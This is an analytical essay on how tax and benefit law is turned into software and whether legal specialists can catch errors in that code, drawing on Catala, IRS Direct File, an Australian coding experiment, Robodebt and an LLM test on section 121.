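When the law changes, much of the work has to be repeated. Merigoux's slides list three programs for French income tax inside the tax administration, written in different languages, so a single amendment may need the same legal decision three times. Dates are easy to get wrong. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) includes a housing-benefit rule that sets an amount for January to September 2023. A language model asked to write the rule extended the period to December 31. The mistaken line looks sensible, and to spot the error a specialist would have to know, or look up, that the amount stopped applying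 after September.

### Arrangements that meet only part of the definition

| What the specialist does | Acts before release | Sees the rules | Can block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs off after reading a summary of test results | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplies reference returns | Yes | No | Only indirectly |
| Writes the specification, then leaves the project | Yes | No | No |
| Reads the rules and sends comments that programmers may ignore | Yes | Yes | No |
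| Finds an error in published code after launch | No | Yes | No |

A tax specialist who signs off on a summary can stop a release but is unlikely to find a legal reason to do so. They could reject a program that failed a third of its tests, as any manager could. They could use their knowledge of tax law only if the summary described a rule.

Specialists who supply reference returns have more influence than their limited involvement with the code suggests. In Han and colleagues' system, a single return that doesn't match the program's output can delay the release, even though the specialist who completed it has no say in that decision. However, each return tests the program only on the facts it contains.

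If programmers may ignore a reviewer's comments, the reviewer is an adviser. This can work well in a good team, but outsiders can't rely on it. Someone who finds an error after launch had no part in building the version they read, though they may improve the next one. A language model in the specialist's role, like the TaxExpertAgent of Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues, doesn't count, however capable it is, because the proposal is for people to do the checking.

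### French administrations: a specification and many phone calls

Merigoux and colleagues studied how French administrative agencies build programs that apply the law. Lawyers in the legal department use the statutes to write a detailed specification in French, including the interpretations the program will need. Programmers in the IT department turn the specification into code, often without consulting the statute. The lawyers then write test cases, and the team compares the program's results with the lawyers' results.

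That is the official division of labor, but when the researchers interviewed lawyers and programmers inside one large administration, they heard that the specification was often incomplete or ambiguous, and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers to get the calculation right. Tight budgets also reduced the number and quality of the test cases. The researchers don't name the administration, and they were promoting an alternative of their own, so these interviews are weak evidence of how common these problems are. The problems are easy to believe, though, because no one can foresee every question a programmer will have, and a phone call is the obvious way to ask. But unless somebody then amends the specification, only the two people on the call know the answer.

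The lawyers in this process take part early and again at the end, and a failed test case can presumably delay a release. They don't see the code, and seeing it would not necessarily help. The French income tax program dates from 1990 and consists of about 80,000 lines in M, a language the tax administration invented for itself, plus 6,000 lines in the general-purpose language C. One article of law may correspond to several rules in different parts of the program. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, reproduces an expression from this code and concludes that nobody except the person who wrote it could tell which article of law it models.

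### Catala: the law and the code in one text

Merigoux and his colleagues designed the programming language Catala so that lawyers could follow the code as it is written. The team copies a provision of the law into a document, writes the code for it directly underneath, and goes on to the next provision. The programmer types while the lawyer reads the provision, explains it and checks each line of code. Programmers call this pair programming, though the pair is normally two programmers.

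Merigoux and colleagues expect lawyers to observe and review Catala code rather than write it themselves. However, nothing is coded without the legal expert's approval, as Huttner, the lawyer who worked on the language's vocabulary, explains in Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*. Under the official guide to Catala, lawyers likewise decide what the program does, while programmers keep the code clean enough to maintain.

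The language also follows the order in which legislatures write. A statute usually states a general rule and adds exceptions further down, whereas most programs test for the special cases first and put the general rule last. Section 121 shows the difference. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the profit that a seller may exclude to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) then replaces this with $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both lived in the home long enough, and neither has used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years. In Catala, the pair writes a base definition under the first paragraph and an exception under the second:

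base: cap = $250,000

exception, if the couple meets the conditions of (b)(2)(A): cap = $500,000

The program uses default logic, which means it checks the exceptions first when it runs. If exactly one applies, the program uses that exception's value, and if none applies, it uses the base value. If two apply and its writers haven't given either priority, the program stops with an error that shows where both are.

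Suppose a couple makes a profit of $420,000 on a house. If they meet the conditions for the exception, their limit is $500,000 and none of the profit is taxable. If one spouse moved in only a year before the sale, the exception doesn't apply. The next paragraph, (b)(2)(B), adds up the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried, which are $250,000 for one and nothing for the other, so the couple pays tax on $170,000. A later paragraph, (b)(4), grants the $500,000 limit to some widows and widowers who sell within two years of their spouse's death. The pair writing the program can add this as another exception under its own paragraph without changing the earlier lines. A lawyer who has to update the program therefore knows where to look, at least when a legislature amends the law by adding a paragraph.

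If two exceptions conflict, the programmer may have made a mistake or the statute may contradict itself, and the lawyer has to decide which. As they work, the pair can also run a test case and get a log of the definitions the program used, each with its place in the statute. This is the kind of trace described earlier, but here a specialist reads it while the rule is still easy to change.

Working this way forces the lawyer to be precise. Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's designers, told Communications of the ACM that he and Lawsky spent hours debating one fine point in a text that she teaches every year. It also takes time. In four two-hour sessions, the team and lawyers who specialized in the US tax code got through about 15% of section 121, including its most commonly used exceptions. For the French housing benefits, the team gathered 106 pages of law and wrote 7,000 lines of code, which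 took 50 hours of pair programming and another 120 hours of legal research and other tasks. They also found that an executive order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47 and lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022.

Merigoux estimates the total effort on the housing benefits at one and a half to two months of one person's work. Lorenzo and colleagues give the length of the French tax code as about 3,500 pages, or 33 times as much text. At the same rate, the whole code would take one person four to six years, not counting amendments. This figure is rough, since some pages are far harder than others and many have nothing to calculate. But it suggests that a government could afford to cover the whole code by pair programming, though a small firm probably could not.

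The veto is part of the team's method, and the language can't enforce it. A programmer could write Catala alone, and Merigoux warns that using the language is not enough without the method. He nevertheless puts the guarantee of fidelity to the law as high as 99%, without explaining how this was measured. The team has proved mathematically that an important step in translating Catala into other languages preserves the meaning of the code, but the proof doesn't show that the lawyer read the statute correctly. The method also doesn't guarantee that the lawyer is a tax specialist, and Merigoux describes Huttner as a specialist in digital law.

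Catala also requires the author to commit to one reading of each provision, as Lorenzo and colleagues point out. Huttner answers that the team adds a note wherever the interpretation is unclear, citing the sources on each side, and lets users choose between readings when the text itself offers distinct options. A later reviewer can at least see from the note that the interpretation was in doubt.

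So far the French tax administration has tried Catala but has not adopted it for its main calculations. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept, one with the tax administration and one with the national family-benefits fund, but no use in production. The housing-benefits program was also a research exercise, meant to replicate a system that the fund was already running (Merigoux, *Experience report*, 2023). The public collection of Catala code now includes part of the income tax.

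The administration chose a less radical change for the program that calculates people's actual tax. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020), Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Protzenko present Mlang, which translates the existing M code into modern programming languages. They tested Mlang against the administration's private test cases and report that the administration was officially moving its production system to it. Mlang makes the old rules easier to run and study, but it doesn't put the law next to them. The paper suggests a successor to M, with better tools for translating tax law, as the natural next step.

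### Direct File: screens, facts and test taxpayers

Direct File let some Americans file their federal returns online with the IRS for free. The IRS had little practice at building filing software or doing the legal analysis it requires, because it had left both to private companies since 2002. State agencies have confirmed that the service is not available for the 2026 filing season, according to Law360's *IRS Direct File Will Not Be Offered In 2026, States Confirm*.

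Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026), in *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*, call the people on the Direct File team who were responsible for fidelity to tax law "taxperts". This group included designers and product managers as well as subject experts, so not all of them were tax specialists in the sense used here. The rules were in a "fact graph", a network in which each fact about a taxpayer depends on others.

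The earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes, is larger for people with a qualifying child. The child must live with the taxpayer and must be under 19, or under 24 and a full-time student, or disabled. If the child is 17 and the taxpayer hasn't yet entered where she lives, the program needs to ask about her home but not about her studies. If the taxpayer then corrects the child's date of birth, making her 22, the program also needs to ask whether she is a student. With a fact graph, the team can state the conditions once and have the program work out which questions are still open.

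In practice the team still specified much of the sequence of screens by hand. The experts therefore had to check both the rules and the questions, and they had better tools for the questions. In 2025 the team introduced an "all-screens" view, which let non-engineers see the program's pages together, but they had no comparable view of the fact graph. The team put off building better tools while it worked on what taxpayers would see, and the government ended the service before the year in which the team had planned to assign engineers to those tools.

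To test the program, the experts invented taxpayer households that together would exercise every calculation and distinction in it. Team members entered each household by hand and recorded their entries. Testers then checked the finished returns for errors, some of which were very hard to spot.

In the summer of 2025, Thomas led user research on this way of working. The researchers held nine sessions with eleven technologists, who had worked on Direct File, other tax products, or benefits applications, and spent a full day looking back with six members of the Direct File team. Participants reported that testing came too late and under time pressure. Usually only an expert could create a test household and tell whether the result was right. Participants also found it easier to see a mistake on a screen than to notice that a screen or question was missing.

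Missing questions are a serious problem for build-time review. If a program has no question about excluded foreign earnings, every page the specialist looks at can still be correct. To notice the gap, the specialist has to go through the law and look for each condition in the program, which is much slower than going through the program and checking that each page looks right. Catala's layout encourages the slower check, because a provision with no code underneath it is visible on the page. The layout helps less if the team left the provision out of the document altogether.

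The researchers talked with few people, seventeen at most, and set out to test their own hypotheses about a tool they wanted to build. They did not count errors or compare teams that involved experts differently. But the complaints about testing are specific and concern the researchers' own product. The research also indicated that subject experts were already deeply involved in design and testing, and that most wanted to contribute more directly. Mundane obstacles often held them back. Experts typed instructions onto screenshots, decisions got stuck in email threads, and small updates waited in a long queue for an engineer.

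Thomas and colleagues propose a tool, Formative Studio, that would let an expert open the fact graph a layer or two at a time, load a saved test household, and display only the pages that affect one tax credit. Experts could attach notes about why the team made a decision and whether lawyers had reviewed it, but only engineers could change the rules. Specialists would see the model much more clearly, but whether they could block a release would depend on how the organization used the tool. The tool would not fully solve the problem of missing questions. An expert could use the graph to find a fact that the program needs but no screen collects, but would have to think of the fact unaided if nobody had put it into the graph.

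Lawsky has since studied the Direct File code, which the government released to the public. In *Direct File as Formalization*, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Pittsburgh Tax Review Symposium* (2026), she argues that Direct File formalizes tax forms and informal guidance rather than the underlying statute and regulations. She means this more as a description than a complaint. She calls Direct File an extraordinary accomplishment for its purpose of preparing returns, and she values the code because it reveals choices that the forms leave implicit.

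Thomas and colleagues describe the fact graph as a model of the tax code. This is close to describing it as a model of the IRS's forms, since the IRS bases its forms on the code. But the difference matters when a specialist decides whether to check the program against the forms or the code. A program that copied the faulty estate tax schedule of 1982 would have passed any check against the form, and only a specialist who compared it with the statute would have had grounds to object.

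## Why coding tax law calls for legal judgement

Before a program can follow the statute instead of the form, somebody must decide what the statute means. Step 1 of the argument for specialists is that this decision involves legal choices, which can be wrong. Some of these choices are obvious from the text, such as what a vague word covers. Others are easy to miss because the provision looks like simple arithmetic.

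### Where a statute leaves the coder a choice

US businesses may deduct their "ordinary and necessary" expenses. No numerical threshold determines whether a business dinner was necessary, so a coder usually turns a vague phrase like this into a question for the user. The coder must also choose how to word the question. "Was this expense for your business?" is broader than the statute, so people will say yes to it more often.

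Open lists cause a different problem. The tax code defines gross income as income from whatever source, then lists examples. A coder who treats the list as complete will leave out unusual income, such as the $4,467 in cash that a couple found inside a secondhand piano. A federal court in Ohio held in 1969 that they owed tax on it.

A statute's syntax can be ambiguous even when each word is clear. Through 2017, US homeowners could deduct the interest on up to $1 million of "acquisition indebtedness", which is money borrowed to buy, build or improve a home, and on up to $100,000 of home equity debt. The statute defined home equity debt as debt secured by the home "other than acquisition indebtedness". Suppose a buyer borrowed $1.1 million at 5% interest. If the exclusion covers everything borrowed to buy the house, the last $100,000 fits neither category, and the buyer can deduct $50,000 a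 year. If it covers only the first $1 million, the rest counts as home equity debt, and the buyer can deduct $55,000. The Tax Court adopted the first reading in *Pau v. Commissioner* in 1997, but the IRS announced in 2010 that it would follow the second.

A section of tax law can borrow a rule from another section and change it. The earned income tax credit borrows its definition of a qualifying child from the section on dependents, but drops the condition that the child must not pay for more than half of their own support. An 18-year-old who lives at home and supports herself can therefore count for the credit, even though her parents can't claim her as a dependent. Code that reuses the function for dependents will wrongly deny the credit. The code for the 2025 deduction cap also failed at a cross-reference, because the income figure used for the cap depends on other sections.

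When two provisions conflict, the program needs a rule that ranks them. For example, US law taxes dividends paid to foreign investors at 30%, while many treaties limit the rate to 15%. France's constitution puts treaties above statutes, but in the United States the later of the two generally prevails, so a coder has to compare dates and find out whether Congress meant to override the treaty.

Anti-avoidance rules depend on purpose. Where the US economic substance rule applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax effects. A program can ask users whether they had such a purpose, but most will say yes, so their answers are little help in applying the rule.

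Finally, some questions depend on facts that nobody can settle while writing the code. For example, the regulations list nine factors for deciding whether a painter who has lost money for four years has a business or a hobby, and none of them is decisive. In Australia, at least, a coder also can't ask a court in advance, because courts there may decide only actual disputes.

General reading skill isn't enough to make these choices well. *Computational Law and Epistemic Trespassing* (Lawsky, 2023) describes a philosophy blog discussion of a proposed tax change that would have made American PhDs more expensive. The relevant subsection was short and had no difficult words, and philosophers are trained to read difficult texts. The blogger still got both the existing law and the proposal wrong, and then made mistakes in his corrections. He reached a roughly correct account with the help of a newspaper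 article. The commenters, one of whom tried formal logic, did no better. This is one anecdote, told by a tax professor with an interest in the value of tax expertise, but programmers who code from the text of the law alone are in much the same position as the philosophers.

A law degree doesn't guarantee the expertise needed to code a given part of tax law. Lawsky points out that corporate lawyers leave the tax work on a large deal to tax lawyers, who themselves specialize in different parts of the field. The 2022 staff directory of the IRS's chief counsel ran to 63 pages and listed some lawyers as assigned to a single paragraph of the tax code. A proposal that requires only "a tax specialist" could therefore put a partnership expert in charge of rules about foreign income.

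### Three people code the same law

In late 2020 an Australian research team measured how far legally trained people make the same choices when they code the same law, in this case copyright rather than tax. Three research assistants, who already worked together on a larger coding project, had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. In the first week, each coded the same four sections of the Copyright Act, which allow fair use of protected works for study, criticism, satire or news reporting. They could not talk to one another, and they coded only the statute, without case law.

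The coders wrote in Turnip, a programming language for rules with exceptions. A coder first defines basic terms, each a statement that can be true or false, such as "the use is for research". The coder then combines the terms into if-then rules and can mark what a person must, may or must not do. If two rules contradict each other and the coder hasn't ranked them, the program reaches no conclusion.

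At the start of the second week, the three met online for two hours and drafted a shared list of key terms. Each then separately coded three other sections, on what copyright covers and when somebody infringes it. They could consult the list but not change it.

For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of shared terms by the average number of terms in the two files. Two coders who used 40 and 60 terms and shared 5 would score 10%. They did the same for whole rules. They then repeated the measurements after cleaning the files, which meant making capitalization consistent, removing words such as "the", putting everything in the present tense and fixing rules that would not run.

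| Average overlap between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Cleaning alone raised agreement from 4% to about 40%, so much of the disagreement was about spelling and style. The figures for rules also include differences that don't affect what the rules do. For example, "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the text doesn't match. One participant handled an exception for computer programs in one rule and another used three, and both versions were technically sound.

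Other differences were legal. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for study is fair. "Shall" makes considering them a duty, but one of the three participants coded them as ordinary facts. In a tax program, the same mistake could let an official skip a compulsory factor. Another participant coded "research or study" as a single term, although a court had treated the two separately. This makes no difference where either is enough, but it would matter if a rule applied only to research.

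The meeting probably helped, but it's hard to tell how much because the participants coded different sections each week and the researchers had no comparison group that skipped the meeting. People who take terms from the same list will also have terms in common even if they interpret the law differently. Three colleagues are too few to represent coders in general, and tax provisions full of amounts and dates might produce more agreement than fair dealing does. Most importantly, three people can agree on a wrong reading. The researchers reached no firm conclusion about how well the code matched the statute because they think only a court can settle what a statute means.

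To bring code closer to the law, they proposed a procedure based on how Australian courts read legislation:

1. Read the provision and identify its key words and conditions.
2. Read it in the context of the whole Act, including the definitions, and of permitted outside material such as case law.
3. Consider what Parliament wanted to achieve.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the courts' general presumptions, for example that legislation does not apply to past events.
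5. Return to the text, settle its legal meaning and start coding.
6. Test the code, for instance on the facts of decided cases.

The *Denkavit* case of 1996 shows what the second and third steps can add. An EU directive let member states refuse tax relief on dividends to parent companies that "do not maintain" their shareholding for two years. Germany required the parent to complete its holding period before the dividend. The European Court of Justice ruled that the parent could complete it afterwards, partly because the directive used the present tense and partly because it was meant to help companies form groups across borders. A coder who stopped after step 1 could easily have made the same mistake as the German legislature.

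The full procedure is slow, and the researchers don't think every provision needs it. They tried the last step with only a few court cases and did not measure whether the procedure made anyone's code more accurate.

### When specialists disagree

If trained colleagues code the same page differently, a specialist who approves a program seems to be certifying one person's reading rather than the law. The mortgage rule is a harder case than the experiment because the Tax Court and the IRS disagreed about it. In 2011 a competent tax lawyer could have approved a program that allowed $50,000 or one that allowed $55,000, and either program would have shown the user only its own figure.

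Specialists who can't agree on the right reading of a tax law can often agree that some readings are wrong. Probably no tax lawyer would defend the income figure in the code for the 2025 deduction cap, for example. A reviewer who only removes indefensible readings still improves the program. Any remaining disagreement is a reason to show users and later reviewers where the law is in doubt.

The simplest way to handle an unclear provision is to record how the coder chose to interpret it. Participants in the copyright experiment put an asterisk beside doubtful terms and described what a person still had to decide. Catala's developers similarly add notes to uncertain provisions. The researchers in the copyright experiment wanted something more robust. A note in the code helps the next reviewer, but a homeowner who sees a deduction of $50,000 won't know the note exists.

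A program can also include several readings of the law and calculate the tax under each. The homeowner would then learn that $5,000 of the deduction is in dispute. Ten independent doubts with two readings each would produce 1,024 combinations, but most doubts don't affect most taxpayers, and the program could display only those that change the amount due.

Using legal judgement to code tax law would give ordinary filers something that richer ones already have. Blank and Osofsky argue in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* that the US has two tiers of tax law. Drafters don't intend most people to understand the statutes, and expect the IRS and private advisers to explain them. Where the law is unclear, a taxpayer with a good adviser can claim the most favorable reasonable position. Taxpayers who rely on the IRS's simplified guidance are in practice stuck with it when it is unfavorable, and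 the IRS can ignore it in an audit when it is favorable. A coder who works from the guidance builds this imbalance into the program.

For questions like the painter's, the best option may be to leave a marked gap and let a person decide. The Australian researchers also suggest more cautious names for results, such as "potential copyright infringement". But the person who fills the gap must be able to answer the question. An official can ask for the painter's records and apply the nine factors, whereas someone filing at home will probably guess.

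### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax data to claim back welfare payments. It applied social security law rather than tax law, but it shows how much damage one wrong reading of the law can do once a government has built it into a system. The scheme also received a great deal of legal advice. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

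The scheme started from 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years. As Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* set out, the system compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit. But the law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight.

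Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300. (These figures are invented.) A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 and claims nothing. She has received $7,800, all of it lawfully. If the employer reports her $26,000 as pay for the whole year, averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job:

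averaged benefit = $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $300) = $250

alleged debt = 13 × ($600 − $250) = $4,550

The scheme could add a 10% penalty. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

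The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces the legal error to a June 2014 Department of Human Services minute. The minute cited a provision of the Social Security Act that permits averaging only in specified circumstances, but concluded that legislation was no barrier to the plan. The two officials behind the idea were not lawyers, and the Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful.

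In November 2014, the Department of Social Services' own lawyers advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation, for which the department was responsible. A former director there called the advice "black and white" in testimony reported by SBS. The legal magazine LSJ notes that the Commission found no evidence that the advice reached Human Services at the time. But Social Services did send its objections in January 2015. Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief for the minister and kept the method. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March stated that there would be no change to how Human Services assessed income. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 had shown that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount.

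As of January 6, 2017, Human Services had still obtained no legal advice of its own on the scheme's use of averaging. Public criticism was growing, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. Social Services asked a lawyer who had helped write the 2014 advice for another opinion, which supported averaging as a "last resort". The Commission found that the new opinion was wrong and inconsistent with the old one, and that pressure from a colleague had influenced the lawyer. Social Services at first gave the Ombudsman only the new opinion. It later supplied the old one, with a false explanation of how Human Services had dealt with its concerns.

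The two opinions differed in their reasoning, though to an outsider they could have looked like an ordinary disagreement among specialists over a difficult provision. The Commissioner was struck by how little attention the departments' lawyers paid to the provisions that governed entitlement and debt. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* adds that, in her view, they normally did not cite legislation. A requirement to link each coded rule to its legal source, and to explain the reading, would at least have made the weakness of the second opinion easier to see.

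Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. In March 2017 a tribunal member held that averages were not enough to prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other recipients had little chance of learning about it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion, which the department paid for but never had finalized. The practice of basing debts solely on averages ended only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General gave an opinion on its legality.

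Specialists who understood the rule gave the right answer before the scheme began, and they did not need to read any code to do so. But they worked for a department that was not building the system, and they had no power to stop it. Some of the people who did have influence hid the problem. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of the six officials referred to it by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to a statement by Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a general manager at Human Services misled Social Services officials during work on the Cabinet submission, and a deputy secretary at Social Services misled the Ombudsman.

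The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments attach any legal advice about the need for new legislation to the proposal it concerns, and that they finalize draft advice within three months or document why they had not. It also recommended opening the business rules of automated systems to independent experts. An expert with access to Robodebt's rules would have found the unlawful step quickly, because it was an arithmetic division.

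### How much of tax law is arithmetic

Much of a tax program is as simple as that division, and a developer could reasonably object that those parts don't need a lawyer. For an employee with one job who takes the standard deduction, the program subtracts the deduction from the wages and applies the tax brackets. Two programmers working independently should get the same result. The Australian researchers also accept that some law needs little interpretation. They consider prescriptive, self-contained rules the easiest to code, and give the example of a section that defines "Parliament" to include the legislatures of the states and territories.

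This is a good argument against making specialists read every line, but a weaker one for leaving them out. The mistakes in the deduction cap and in Robodebt were also in lines of simple arithmetic, where the calculations were correct but used the wrong income figure.

A specialist could therefore begin by sorting the provisions according to whether they need legal judgement. Once the specialist has confirmed which income the tax brackets apply to, programmers can code and test the brackets themselves, which leaves the specialist more time for definitions, exceptions and cross-references. The time saved would depend on how much of a tax program is plain arithmetic, which can't be measured by an experiment on copyright.

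## How well specialists find errors in a model

The time that specialists save on plain arithmetic is useful only if they then find the errors in the definitions and cross-references. Step 3 of the argument assumes that they will. For a review to remove an error, the specialist must be able to read the rule, notice that it is wrong, and be free to get it changed. These chances multiply. Suppose a specialist can read 80% of the rules, notices 80% of the errors in them, and gets 80% of those fixed:

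0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Almost half of the errors stay in the program. Researchers have measured noticing far more often than the other two, mostly in case-time review, where a person judges one result at a time. Few studies follow lawyers who work on the program itself.

### Reading the rules

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to turn it into a web tool that asked debtors questions and predicted whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two young computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional experience.

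Under the rules in the excerpt, bankruptcy does not cancel debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and it cancels student debt only if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Courts disagree about what undue hardship means, but nobody disputes that each debt must be assessed separately. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may be able to have the loan canceled.

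| | Teams with a law student (6) | Teams without one (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice on all three kinds of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Recognized "undue hardship" as ambiguous | 6 | 0 |
| Used a stricter hardship rule than the courts | 5 | 1 |

The teams with a law student did hardly any better on the undisputed part of the law, though with so few teams the study could have missed a modest benefit. The law students knew the law and told their partners nothing incorrect when they discussed the statute directly, but they couldn't see how their partners had turned it into code. Only one of the six asked any questions about the code, and another asked to see what the website would look like without the code.

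Most of the pairs therefore communicated through outlines and flowcharts. One outline left it unclear whether the program should stop or continue after the user answered "yes". In another pair, the computer scientist dropped some of the flowchart's paths and messages and added others, so a lawyer who had approved the flowchart would not have approved the finished program.

In the one mixed team that got the debts right, the law student asked what each file did and eventually wrote instructions in the if-then form that programmers use. The computer scientist asked about the court decisions that the law student read aloud.

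The participants were beginners, and the mixed teams spent an average of less than three hours on the task. Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to well-funded firms with long experience, such as the maker of TurboTax. A tax lawyer who has worked with the same programmers for ten years has had time to learn how they think. The law students were also helping to build the tool, and a reviewer who gets the finished rules might approach them differently. Even so, the study shows that a lawyer can understand a statute well and still miss what a program does with it.

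More readable code should help specialists find errors. *Eiger* (2022) presents a framework for writing regulations as code that requires specialists only to be able to audit the code, since it considers it unrealistic for people to become experts in both software and a field of law. In a trial, consultants worked with the framework's designers to encode real regulations. This shows that specialists can take part, but not how many errors they would find alone.

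Catala's developers asked 15 law students in Paris how readable they found its code. According to *Catala*, the students heard a half-hour presentation about the language and a fifteen-minute briefing on the first paragraph of section 121, the rule on profits from selling a home. They then had ten minutes with the code for that paragraph, answered questions about it, and answered them again after a discussion. The developers report that the students received the layout of code beside law fairly well, but gave mixed answers when asked whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says.

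The developers believe that lawyers who knew the US rules and had basic training in Catala could be confident enough to certify the code. But the study recorded the students' opinions of the code, not how many errors they could find in it. A reviewer who finds code easy to read may approve it too quickly.

### Noticing what is wrong

Catala's developers have found an error in an official calculator. France pays family benefits to households with children, and the amount depends on the number of children, the household's income and where it lives. They coded the whole calculation in Catala from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and executive orders. They compared their results with those of the official online simulator and found no differences.

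The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so the team had nothing to compare for that case. But its source code was public, as part of the OpenFisca project, and the relevant file had only 365 lines. When the team read it closely, they found an unrelated mistake. The code left out an exception in article L755-12, under which the income cap on the benefits does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories.

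OpenFisca's code was corrected after the researchers disclosed the error, and *Catala* mentions no other confirmation, such as a ruling or a statement by the benefits agency. The error was in a simulator, so the paper does not establish that any family received the wrong amount. It also does not say whether a lawyer or a programmer found the error.

This is good evidence that close reading can find errors that a comparison of results misses. Presumably none of the comparison cases was a well-off family with one child in an overseas territory. But the readers had just worked through every article themselves, so they were far better prepared than a reviewer opening someone else's program for the first time. The file was also much shorter than the French income tax program, which has about 80,000 lines and is more than 200 times as long.

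Specialists can also find flaws in the law itself, as Lawsky did in section 121. People who have to sell their home before completing the required two years, for instance because of a new job, can still exclude part of the profit. The statute scales the normal dollar limit to the share of that time they completed. For married couples, it refers to two possible limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't settle which applies when only one spouse has completed the two years.

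Suppose a man has owned and lived in his house since 1996. He marries in January 1999, his wife moves in, and they sell a year later because her job has moved. He has completed his two years, and she has completed 12 of 24 months. One reading adds up their individual limits, and the other reduces the couple's joint limit:

sum of individual limits = $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000

reduced joint limit = 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

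In a variant of the second reading, the couple may count the longer of their two periods, and the joint limit stays at $500,000. The IRS has since adopted regulations that use the sum of the individual limits, so the couple can exclude up to $375,000, but a programmer who had only the statute could have coded any of the three readings.

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in May 2024, could find this flaw. They tried three prompts, each revealing more than the last, then repeated them with a version of section 121 that GPT-4o had written in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A person with legal training marked each answer right or wrong and calculated what share of the three relevant provisions the model had identified and applied.

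| What the prompt contained | Statute only | Statute and Prolog rules |
|---|---|---|
| A request to find any inconsistency | Wrong (66%) | Wrong (66%) |
| A hint that two rules sometimes give different outcomes | Wrong (33%) | Wrong (66%) |
| The words "whichever is applicable" | Right (100%) | Right (66%) |

GPT-4o succeeded only when the prompt quoted the exact phrase, and by then an expert had already done the hardest part. The researchers ran each prompt once and had one person mark the answers, so one success in three is not a reliable estimate of the model's error rate. GPT-4o is also several generations out of date. The researchers used GPT-5 later in the study, but only to improve the Prolog code, and did not ask it to find the flaw unaided. The specialist found a flaw that a 2024 model missed without help, but a current model might well find it.

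GPT-5's work on the code shows another way in which a specialist can help. It compared the Prolog rules with Lawsky's own published code for section 121, and the comparison exposed four errors:

- The rules contained only one of the two readings, so they could never reveal a conflict.
- They reduced the exclusion according to how long the seller had lived in the house. The law uses the shortest of three periods: residence, ownership, and the time since the seller last used the exclusion.
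- They reduced it even for sellers who had completed the full two years, if those sellers had moved for a job.
- They let one spouse's history qualify both spouses.

These errors can be expensive. Suppose someone rents a house for a year, buys it, and sells it six months later because of a new job. With 18 months of residence but only 6 of ownership, the correct limit is 6/24 of $250,000, or $62,500. The faulty rules would have allowed 18/24, or $187,500. The team had already run and debugged the code, which removed syntax errors but left these. Lawsky supplied a sound model for comparison and didn't have to read any of the faulty one.

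A specialist's own answers can also be wrong. *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes undercover visits to 19 paid preparers. Seventeen calculated the wrong refund, with errors ranging from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. The office also estimated from IRS data for 2006 to 2009 that 60% of returns by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves.

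That gap may be partly because people with complicated finances are more likely to hire help. Many American preparers also have no professional license, so these figures don't describe tax lawyers. The preparers were filling in returns, so the figures don't measure build-time or case-time review either. But they matter when a team tests a program by treating completed returns as the correct answers.

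### When the computer has already given an answer

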